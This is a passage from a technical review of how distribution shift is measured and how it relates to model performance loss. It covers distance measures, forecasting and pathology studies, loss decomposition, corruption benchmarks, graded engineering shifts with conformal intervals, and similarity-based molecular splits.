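The gaps average 3 days, so $W_1=3$. Four of the five stays at the training hospital lasted at most 4 days, compared with two of five at the second hospital, a difference of $0.8-0.4=0.4$. No other cut-off gives a larger difference, so $D=0.4$. If the longest stay had been 34 days instead of 14, $W_1$ would be 7 and $D$ would still be 0.4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends only on the order of the values, not on how far apart they are, whereas a single very long stay can dominate the Wasserstein distance.

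The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ over the target cases:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the two hospitals' age groups is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)\approx0.22$. Swapping the hospitals gives 0.19, so a report has to state the direction. The divergence becomes infinite as soon as the target contains an input with no training probability, such as the 14-day stay. That makes it sensitive to a failure of overlap, but it is infinite whether one patient in a thousand is new or half of them are. It also ignores how similar two values are, so a 6-day stay counts as just as new to the training hospital as a 60-day stay.

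Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares cases in pairs, using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is $k(x,z)=\exp(-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for cases much further apart than $\sigma$. With $x,x'$ drawn from $p$ and $z,z'$ from $q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z).$$

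MMD is large when cases resemble others from their own dataset more than they resemble cases from the other one. It handles many features at once, but its value depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is far too large, every pair of cases looks alike and MMD is close to zero. Once the two datasets have no similar cases left, moving them further apart hardly changes MMD.

These four measures each give one number for a whole dataset. The distance to the nearest training points gives a number for each case. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, compute it from an image classifier's embedding, the list of numbers $f_i$ into which the classifier condenses image $i$ just before it picks a class. They average the distances to the $K=25$ nearest training images $n_i^{(k)}$,

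$$AD_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert f_i-n_i^{(k)}\right\rVert_2,$$

and flag an image if its value exceeds the 99th percentile among held-out images from the training distribution. About 1% of ordinary images should therefore get a flag. Counting every flagged image as an error improved an existing method of estimating accuracy without labels. Its typical error fell by a median of 30% over 13 classification tasks. On a task with photographs from wildlife cameras, the estimates got worse, because the held-out images did not include every species.

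This measure shows which cases lack support in the training data, but it misses changes in proportions. Every older patient at the second hospital has close neighbours in the training hospital's data, so the average distance would barely change even though their share rose from 20% to 50%.

### Units, features and ordinary variation

If the hospitals recorded stays in hours, the Wasserstein distance in the example would be 72, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would still be 0.4. When a distance combines several features, the feature with the largest numbers dominates unless the analyst rescales them, and the analyst must choose how. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, rescaled 30 datasets, with values up to 120 million, to the range from 0 to 1. With this method, one extreme value can leave all the others in its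 dataset very close together.

Comparing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have diabetes and half have heart failure. At the training hospital, the same half has both conditions and the other half has neither, while every patient at the second hospital has exactly one. The distance on each feature is zero, yet the two hospitals have no type of patient in common. Because every measure depends on an assumption about what makes datasets alike, *DISC* (2026), a study of time-series data, compares ten versions to find out whether their usefulness varies with the model and the task.

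A raw distance also needs a baseline, because two random samples from the same population differ by chance. If ten patients from the same hospital were randomly split into two groups of five, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be 0.4 or more about 87% of the time (ignoring ties). The difference in the example is therefore no evidence of a shift. Repeatedly drawing batches of the size expected in use from the training distribution shows how large the distance usually gets by chance.

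Guan and Zhou measured shift in tumour images relative to ordinary variation. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from their reference hospitals, measured each batch's distance from the full reference set, and used the average distance as their unit. This probably understates ordinary variation, since each batch was part of the set they compared it with. The three reference hospitals also used the same type of scanner, so the unit excludes variation from routine equipment changes. With a more varied baseline, the two outside hospitals would have been fewer units away.

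Repeated batches also give a threshold with a known limit on the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs at the cutoff for the most extreme fraction $\alpha$ of $K$ batches from the training distribution, and show that a new batch without any shift triggers an alarm with a probability of at most $\alpha+1/(K+1)$. At $\alpha=5\%$, this limit is 9.8% with 20 batches and 5.5% with 200. It requires only that the new batch be interchangeable with the earlier ones, so it holds for any distance if the analyst draws the batches separately from the reference data. An alarm indicates that the inputs have changed by more than chance would explain, but in a large enough sample that change may be very small.

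### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested directly whether distance identifies the shifts that harm a model. They used two forecasters pretrained on many kinds of time series, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without training them further. The data came from 1,248 road sensors in three datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds, and LargeST-SD counts vehicles. Each model received a sensor's last 512 readings and forecast the next 12.

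In every dataset, the researchers compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a held-out geographical cluster. For the two time-based comparisons, they computed the Wasserstein distance between each sensor's readings under the two conditions and averaged it over sensors. They measured performance loss as the percentage change in mean absolute error. The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for the third, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

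| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| | New sensors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| | New sensors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
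| | New sensors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

In seven of the nine settings, both models did better after the shift. Off-peak hours were the furthest from the reference in every dataset, and the error there fell by 28% to 55%. In LargeST-SD, weekends were the closest to the reference and were the only shift that raised the error.

To pool the datasets, the researchers divided each distance by the largest in its dataset and averaged the two models' performance losses. The rank correlation between shift size and performance loss was −0.47 ($p=0.20$). It was −0.25 when they measured shift size with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and −0.41 when they used the plain difference in means.

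The correlation is probably negative because some periods are easier to forecast than others. Off-peak traffic differs most from peak traffic and is also calmer, so any forecaster makes smaller errors on it. Bishi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, this time measuring performance loss by how much each model's advantage over a simple historical average shrank. The correlation was then 0.02 ($p=0.98$). LargeST-SD weekends were still the worst of the nine settings. Chronos-2's forecasts there were off by an average of 26.1 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 21.6 for the historical average. The new sensors in METR-LA no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average had lost even more accuracy there.

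The choice of loss can determine whether performance appears to improve or worsen. In LargeST-SD's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34% while a measure of relative error rose by 63%, because an error of the same size is a larger share of the flow when traffic is light.

With only nine settings, the correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval from about −0.65 to 0.67, by a standard approximation that treats the settings as independent. The study thus shows that distance can be a very poor guide to loss, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong relation in general. It also covers only two models and one kind of data. Some individual results are fragile too. When the researchers resampled calendar days, the interval for TimesFM's 8% ran from −2% to 20%. The sign of the result for new sensors in LargeST-SD depended on how many clusters they divided the map into. The weekend result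 for Chronos-2 is firmer, with an interval from 13% to 45%, though nearly all the loss occurred on Saturdays (67%, against 2% on Sundays).

### Why a change of level can leave the error unchanged

Chronos-2 rescales every window of readings before it forecasts. It subtracts the window's mean $m(x)$, divides by its standard deviation $s(x)$, passes the result to a network $g$, and reverses the rescaling on the output:

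$$z=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},\qquad f(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,g(z).$$

Now multiply every reading by $a>0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$ and the standard deviation $a\,s(x)$, so the network receives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\,m(x)+b)}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},$$

exactly what it received before. Its output is the same, and reversing the new rescaling gives

$$f(ax+b)=\big(a\,m(x)+b\big)+a\,s(x)\,g(z)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

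If the true future $y$ changes in the same way, to $ay+b$, the absolute error is $|ay+b-af(x)-b|=a\,|y-f(x)|$. When only the level changes ($a=1$), the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance is $|b|$ because every quantile has moved by $b$. For example, if every sensor counted 1,000 more vehicles, the distance would be 1,000 and the performance loss would be zero. If traffic halved, the absolute error would also halve.

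TimesFM normalises with running averages that have the same property. Bishi and colleagues confirmed the result on the released models. Adding 1,000 to the readings changed Chronos-2's error by 0.78%, which they put down to rounding, and changed TimesFM's negligibly.

The derivation explains why a large distance can be harmless, but not why performance fell on Saturdays in LargeST-SD. Normalisation does not seem to be the full explanation, because distances between the normalised windows predicted the losses no better, with a correlation of −0.56 over the 18 combinations of model and setting. A likelier reason is that these distances ignore the order of the readings. A day with a morning peak and a day with an afternoon peak can contain the same readings, so the distance between them is zero, but they need quite different forecasts.

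Retraining experiments also suggest that weekend traffic follows a different pattern. Graph WaveNet, a model trained on the traffic data, had a weekend error of about 15 when its training windows included weekends and about 29 when it was trained on the same number of weekday windows alone. For the frozen models, knowing whether a day fell on a weekend was more useful than any distance measure. A rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends had a lower error than either frozen model alone, although choosing the rule required past outcomes from both.

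### Where larger distances do go with larger losses

Bishi and colleagues themselves cite a contrary result, the correlation of more than 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found between Wasserstein distance and forecasting error. Chen and colleagues trained forecasters on one dataset, of traffic or electricity use, and applied them to many others. They summarised each dataset by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of windows of 48 readings and used the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions:

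$$d^2=\lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2\sqrt{\Sigma_p\Sigma_q}\right).$$

The covariance describes how readings at different times vary together, so this distance captures some of the temporal pattern that the traffic study's measures leave out. The comparison was also easier, because datasets on electricity and Covid-19 deaths differ more than two days of the week do. The outcome was the error on each target dataset, rather than the increase over the error on the training data. Some datasets are hard for any model, and if these tended to be the more distant ones, error would correlate with distance even if the shift caused no loss.

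Studies that measured the increase in error found weaker relations. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tests climate emulators, fast models that imitate slower climate simulations. It measures the size of a shift by the energy distance, which is related to MMD. This distance correlated positively with the increase in error in every grouping by region, season or physical process, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.57. Even at 0.57, a straight-line fit on distance explains only about a third of the variation in the increase in error.

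*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), a study of detectors for impaired radio signals, found an average rank correlation of 0.50 between the size of the shift and the loss in AUC, and 42 of 52 trends were positive. Detectors with similar AUCs on familiar data deteriorated at very different rates under the same shifts, so a single distance value could not have predicted the loss correctly for all of them.

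The highest correlations come from Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TabMF*. They use encoders, which are models that condense a whole table of data, outcomes included, into a list of numbers. On nine public prediction tasks, one of them hospital readmission, they compared the distance between the lists for the original and shifted data with the average drop in accuracy over many models, which ranged from 2 to 35 percentage points. The rank correlation was 0.93 and 0.92 for their two encoders, and −0.15 for an older one. With so few tasks, Kamel and colleagues draw no conclusion about which encoder is best. Including the outcomes may well explain part of the success, since it lets the distance reflect changes in how outcomes relate to the rest of the data, but a hospital that has outcomes for its own patients can compute the model's error directly.

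Someone with labelled cases at various distances from the training data can test whether distance predicts their own model's performance. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for models that predict molecular binding, sorts the cases by distance and divides them into four to eight bins of equal size. It then correlates the average distance in each bin with the model's performance there. The slope of the fitted line estimates how much performance falls per unit of distance, which the correlation doesn't measure. With so few bins, the correlation must be strong to pass the usual test of significance, beyond about −0.95 for four bins or −0.71 for eight.

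### Distance has no sign

A distance is never negative, so it cannot show whether a shift improves or worsens performance. In the pathology study by Guan and Zhou, the tumour classifier got much worse at the hospital with the smaller distance and slightly better at the one with the larger distance. The AUC of a membership model did not predict this difference either, because it was about double the baseline at both hospitals, close to its maximum of 1. Images from both hospitals were easy to tell from the reference images, probably because each hospital used a different scanner and stain, but the difference mattered for recognising tumours at only one of them.

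Guan and Zhou measured the model's confidence at the two hospitals by averaging how far its predicted probabilities lay from 0.5 and doubling the result, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the AUC collapsed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the one where it held up. They drew 20 batches from each hospital, but each hospital's batches are samples of the same images, so the evidence still comes from only two hospitals. Confidence is also unreliable further from the training data. Roschewitz and Glocker note that classifiers often become overconfident there, so performance estimates based on confidence come out too high.

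Nguyen and colleagues measure shift less directly, by briefly retraining the last part of a model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled held-out cases from the training distribution. If the model can easily do both, the training data probably gave it little information about cases like those in the new batch. On 14 datasets, their method flagged harmless shifts much less often than other detectors did. Their proof that the method works covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it.

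None of these methods can reveal a purely conditional shift, because inputs, predictions and confidence all stay the same when only the outcomes change. For the second hospital, every distance is the same whether the error is 13% or 18%. If every yes-or-no outcome were reversed, a model that had been right 90% of the time would be right 10% of the time, but the distance would be zero. Any limit on the loss derived from unlabelled inputs therefore depends on an assumption about how much the relation between inputs and outcomes can have changed.

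### Dividing a loss into its causes

Once some outcomes from the target are available, an analyst can ask how much of the loss came from each kind of shift. Cai and colleagues call their method for this DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. Let $R_p(x)$ be the model's average loss on cases with inputs $x$ under the training relation, and $R_q(x)$ the same under the target relation. The two are comparable only where both distributions have cases, so the method introduces a shared distribution,

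$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both and none to inputs that occur in only one. The performance loss is then the sum of three differences:

$$\epsilon_q(h)-\epsilon_p(h)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{harder mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_q-R_p]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_q]}_{\text{newer cases}}.$$

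The harder-mix term is large if the cases that both places share are harder than the training cases as a whole. Reweighting the training data towards those shared cases may be enough. The changed-relation term compares the two relations on the same inputs. When this term is the largest, the model needs new labelled data or an input that accounts for the change. The newer-cases term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were absent from training or are much more common in the target. The remedy is to collect such cases.

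For the readmission model, the two age groups make up 80% and 20% of $p$ and 50% each of $q$. They make up 68.3% and 31.7% of the shared distribution.

| Mix of patients | Under 70 | 70 and over | Error, training relation | Error, second hospital's relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 20% | 10% | |
| Shared | 68.3% | 31.7% | 11.17% | 14.34% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 50% | | 18% |

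The error rises from 10% to 11.17% with the harder mix, to 14.34% with the changed relation, and to 18% with the newer cases, so the 8-point loss splits into 1.17, 3.17 and 3.66 points. Changing the mix and the relation one after the other attributed either 5 points or 2 to the relation, depending on the order. DISDE attributes 3.17 points to it, because the method multiplies the 10-point rise among older patients by their 31.7% share of the shared distribution. This is a reasonable compromise but still a convention, and another choice of $s$ would give a different figure. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on this choice.

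The newer-cases term is 3.66 points here even though the training hospital had treated patients of every kind. To see what happens outside the overlap, suppose that 10% of the second hospital's patients are on dialysis and the rest are split equally between the age groups. The training hospital had no dialysis patients, and the model's error rate on them is 40%. The overall error is now 20.2%, and the newer-cases term rises to 5.71 points. The other terms hardly change, at 1.25 and 3.25, because the dialysis patients have no weight in the shared distribution. The method does not assess whether the relation has changed for these patients, since there is no training relation to compare.

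Real records have too many inputs for such a table, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a membership model fitted to the inputs alone. If it is fitted to equal numbers of cases from each place, the analyst weights each training case by its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its predicted probability of coming from the training data. In the hospital example, a training patient aged 70 or over would get a weight of 0.71 and a younger one 0.38. The analyst then averages the predictive model's observed losses with these weights.

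Cai and colleagues applied the method to shifts whose cause they knew. The first three rows below show results for models that predict employment, and the last two for models that classify land use from satellite images. All figures are in percentage points.

| Training data and target | Harder mix | Changed relation | Newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
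| Only people aged up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Earlier to later satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| The same images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

People in Maryland are better educated on average, so when the model wasn't given education, people who looked similar to it differed in their chance of having a job. The method attributed most of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the method attributed almost all the loss to newer cases, and training on data from all ages helped. When older people were scarce but not absent, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, although newer cases were still the largest term. The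 border between the two terms for the mix of inputs is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so a large newer-cases term does not prove that reweighting will fail.

The method explains differences in average loss, such as error rates, but not differences in the c-statistic, which depends on pairs of cases. It also gives no valid result if the two distributions don't overlap at all.

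DANN, in the last row of the table, trains a model to represent the training and target images so similarly that a classifier can hardly tell them apart. This reduced the loss due to differences in the inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But images with similar representations no longer had the same relation to land use in both periods, which accounted for a loss of 5.3 points. The total loss was about 7 points with or without DANN.

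## How are tests of increasing severity built?

Distance does not reliably predict performance loss, so developers who want to know how a model deteriorates have to measure the loss at several severities. This requires a series of test sets with known outcomes, each further from the training data than the last. Collecting these in the field could take years, so developers usually build them from data they already have. They can corrupt the inputs of an ordinary test set, split the data by a physical variable such as temperature, or hold out groups of similar cases. Each approach gives a curve of performance against severity, but performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the shift.

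### Damaging the inputs by fixed amounts

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for most later tests of this kind. It introduced ImageNet-C, which uses programs to imitate 15 types of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting, and four digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Each program runs at five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same with a set of much smaller images in ten classes.

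A developer trains a classifier on clean images only, freezes it, and counts its errors on the clean validation images and on each damaged set. The photographs, their labels and the classifier are the same at every level, so any rise in error comes from the damage. This construction isolates the shift better than the other two do, but its shifts only imitate real ones.

A level is a setting of the program that corrupts the data, such as the amount of noise it adds. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) state the settings in physical units where they can. Their test, for detectors that search drone images for missing people, has three levels for each of nine corruptions. The low-light corruption reduces the light to 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the original, a loss of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops (one stop halves the light). At the darkest level, which corresponds to a dim dusk, none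 of the three detectors found anyone in either of two datasets.

For most of the other corruptions, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose an image statistic, such as contrast, and checked that its average over 20 fixed images moved in the right direction from each level to the next. Level 3 of a corruption is therefore harsher than level 2, at least on average, but the check doesn't show that level 3 is equally hard across corruptions. At level 3, smoke and dust reduce contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust.

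Calibrating severity levels by image similarity does not make them equally hard across types of corruption. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) set their levels using two standard measures of how closely a corrupted image matches the original. They then tested three image classifiers that were right on 70% to 75% of clean ImageNet images. At level 5, accuracy was 5% to 9% under Gaussian noise and 47% to 54% when patches of the image were masked. Patch masking was the mildest corruption on ImageNet for all three classifiers, but on a collection of bird photographs the mildest was fog for one classifier and a form of pixel dropout for the other two. Levels adjusted to be equally hard on one dataset would probably not be equally hard on another.

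Corruptions also differ in how quickly performance falls from one level to the next. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP, a widely used image model, gets visibly worse results starting at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, blurring the distant part of the scene worsened results by 18% at the lightest of three levels and by 182% at the heaviest. The effects of several of its other 22 corruptions differed far less between levels.

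The same corruption at the same level can be more severe in one dataset than in another. AegisBench scales motion blur to the size of the image, so at level 3 the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most of the people in both datasets are a similar size in pixels, so the longer blur hides them much more.

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for unequal difficulty by comparing every classifier with AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}$ is a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at level $s$, its corruption error is

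$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

For ResNet-50, a newer network, this was 0.57 for changes in brightness and 0.89 for frosted-glass blur, with an average of 0.77 over the 15 corruptions. On clean images, its error rate was 24% and AlexNet's was 44%, a ratio of 0.55. The newer network therefore made 45% fewer errors on clean images but, on this average, only 23% fewer on damaged ones. A relative version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, so that it measures performance loss:

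$$\text{Relative }CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets by this measure. Both scores compare one network with another, so they still do not put the levels of different corruptions on a common scale.

The synthetic low-light test correctly indicated that the detectors would fail in the dark, but not whether further training would help. In 300 real drone photographs taken at night, the detectors found 2 of 759 people, almost as poor a result as at the darkest synthetic level. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then trained the detectors further on the milder low-light levels. This raised the share of people found at the darkest synthetic level by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the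 real night photographs.

### Cutting the data along a physical variable

Engineers often know in advance which variable will fall outside the range of their data. They may need to predict the strength of concrete older than any they have tested, or a power plant's output on a day hotter than any on record. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) use such variables to build a three-rung "shift ladder".

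For the power plant, the variable is air temperature. On the random rung, they keep only the coolest 75% of hours, train on a random 70% of these and test on the rest. On the soft rung, they use hours of every temperature and assign each one to the training side with probability

$$\pi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}},$$

where $z$ is the temperature in standard deviations from its mean. An hour one standard deviation cooler than average has an 82% chance of going to the training side, and an hour one standard deviation warmer has an 18% chance. Both sides cover the whole range, but the target side is mostly warm. Since the assignment depends only on an input, this is a pure covariate shift, and the density ratio is known exactly: it is proportional to $e^{1.5z}$. On the hard rung, they train on the coolest 75% of hours and test on the hottest 25%, so there is no overlap in temperature.

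Five of the seven datasets have a hard test of this kind. In the other two, the inputs largely overlap, but their relation to the outcome changes. This happens in one dataset because jet engines develop a new kind of fault, and in the other because the season changes from autumn to winter for an air-quality sensor.

| Prediction | Training side | Hard-rung target | Growth in typical error | Abstention by the weighted method |
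|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days | 3.6-fold | 97% |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold | 100% |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold | 95% |
| Yacht resistance | Lower speeds for the hull | Higher speeds | 70-fold | 100% |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold | 100% |
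| Remaining life of a jet engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4-fold | 37% |
| Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December | From 1 December | 2-fold | 68% |

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that give an interval instead of a single number. 95% of a method's intervals should contain the true value, and the share that actually do is the method's coverage.

Four of the methods use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into an interval. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside some labelled cases, called calibration cases, and records how far the model's prediction is from the truth in each. With 19 calibration cases, the interval for a new case extends above and below the prediction by the largest of the 19 errors. If the new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one in 20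 chance of being the largest. The interval therefore contains the truth at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor, although a poor model has wider intervals. This guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, and under a distribution shift they generally are not.

A weighted version can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It weights each calibration case and the new case by the density ratio. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, no finite interval can reach 95% coverage, and the method abstains. With 50 calibration cases of weight 1, for example, a new case of weight 2 has 3.8% of the total and gets a finite interval, but the method abstains for a new case of weight 3, which has 5.7%.

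The table gives the average coverage of seven of the 12 methods over the seven datasets. Width is the average width of the interval as a fraction of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Random | Soft | Soft, worst subgroup | Hard | Width, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
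| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

On the random rung, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of cases on every dataset. On the hard rung, the 11 methods that always answer averaged between 0.40 and 0.75. A test of their rankings showed no method to be consistently better than the others, but with seven datasets the test had little power.

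Tree-based models and Gaussian processes fail in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. For buildings with 40% glazing, two such models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the same as they predicted for 25% glazing, but the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals contained the true value for 2% to 4% of these buildings, with or without conformal calibration. A Gaussian process gives wider intervals farther from its training data, but sometimes they are so wide that they are useless. With default settings, its intervals contained the true value for every target case in the ship data, but they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes.

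The weighted method abstained on 85% of hard-rung cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets without overlap. Abstaining is the right response without overlap, since the calibration cases then contain no information about errors in the target region. The few intervals the method did give were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, it answered about eight cases per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

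On the soft rung, abstention came mainly from a shortage of relevant calibration cases. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2/\sum_j w_j^2$. If one of 100 calibration cases has 50 times the weight of each other case, the effective size is about 8.5. The weighted method abstained on 76% of soft-rung cases in the yacht data, where the effective size was 7, and on at most 1% in the datasets where it was above 120. Using the exact density ratio instead of an estimate did not reduce abstention. On the six datasets where the exact ratio could be used, abstention was 28% with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

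The ladder also shows how far a developer can rely on tuning, which means choosing a model's settings by their results on held-out training-side data. Lawal and colleagues compared the apparent improvement from tuning on those data with the improvement on each test set. The rank correlation between the two was 0.33 on the random rung and 0.40 on the soft rung, but 0.04 on the hard rung. Tuning the Gaussian process harmed its conformal version in the ship data, where coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.54, but helped it in the heating data, where coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

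Rungs are not comparable across datasets, just as levels are not comparable across corruptions. On the hard rung, the methods that always answer had an average coverage of 0.46 in the five datasets without overlap and 0.81 in the other two. A ladder with three rungs also leaves a large gap between a shift with full overlap and one with none. Lawal and colleagues fixed the steepness at 1.5, but they point out that varying it and the cut-off would replace the three rungs with a curve.

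### Separating cases that resemble one another

Proteins and genomes have no single variable like temperature to sort by, but researchers can judge whether two of them are alike. In *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) use such judgements to build a graded test called Spectra.

The developer first defines when two samples count as similar. For a collection of different proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues require that more than 30% of positions match when the two sequences are aligned. For variants of one protein, where a single mutation can matter, they require at least one shared mutation. The developer then draws a graph in which each sample is a point and a line joins every similar pair.

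Spectra then puts the samples in the graph in random order, keeps the first, and deletes each of its neighbours with a probability called the spectral parameter. It repeats this with the next remaining sample until it has processed them all. Suppose that sample A is similar to B and C, C is also similar to D, and E is similar to none of them. With a parameter of 1 and the order A, B, C, D, E, Spectra keeps A, deletes B and C, and keeps D and E. No two of the remaining samples are similar, so no test sample will be similar to a training sample, however they are divided. With a parameter of 0, all five remain and the split is an ordinary random split. Values in between leave some similar pairs.

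Finally, Spectra divides the remaining samples 80:20 into training and test sets, and the developer trains and tests a new model. Ektefaie and colleagues do this for 21 values of the parameter, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with three random splits at each. That makes 63 models, which took between an hour (for a logistic regression) and five days (for a large protein model). Plotting performance against the parameter gives the spectral performance curve, and the area under it summarises performance over the whole range.

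Cross-split overlap, the share of test samples that are similar to at least one training sample, shows how demanding a benchmark is. One widely used benchmark for recognising protein folds has separate tests at the level of protein families and of broader superfamilies. The overlap is 97% in the family test and 71% in the superfamily test, where the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower. A benchmark of how drugs bind to proteins still had an overlap of 76% when split by date, so testing on later data does not ensure that the test samples differ from the training samples in other ways.

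Performance fell along the whole curve in every task that Ektefaie and colleagues studied in detail. One task was to predict how brightly variants of a jellyfish protein glow. For ESM2, a model pretrained on protein sequences and then fine-tuned by the researchers, the rank correlation between predicted and measured brightness fell from above 0.9 at a parameter of 0 to below 0.4 at 1. Performance held up better in predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotics rifampicin and pyrazinamide, where ESM2 and a convolutional network still had AUCs above 0.7 with no overlap.

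The AUC of a logistic regression for predicting rifampicin resistance fell from above 0.9 to chance. Ektefaie and colleagues connect this drop to the failure of commercial tests based on the few common mutations that cause most rifampicin resistance. Many rare mutations also cause it, and some are concentrated in particular regions. The tests later misclassified large groups of patients in some of those regions. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that a spectral curve could have revealed this weakness before the tests came into use. This argument relies on hindsight, but the logistic regression had the same weakness because it used only the presence or absence of mutations in its training data.

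The parameter's meaning varies by dataset. A value of 0.025 reproduces the 97% overlap of the protein-family test, and 0.55 reproduces the 76% overlap of the drug-binding test. A curve is easier to interpret if the report also gives the overlap at each point.

### What can spoil a graded test

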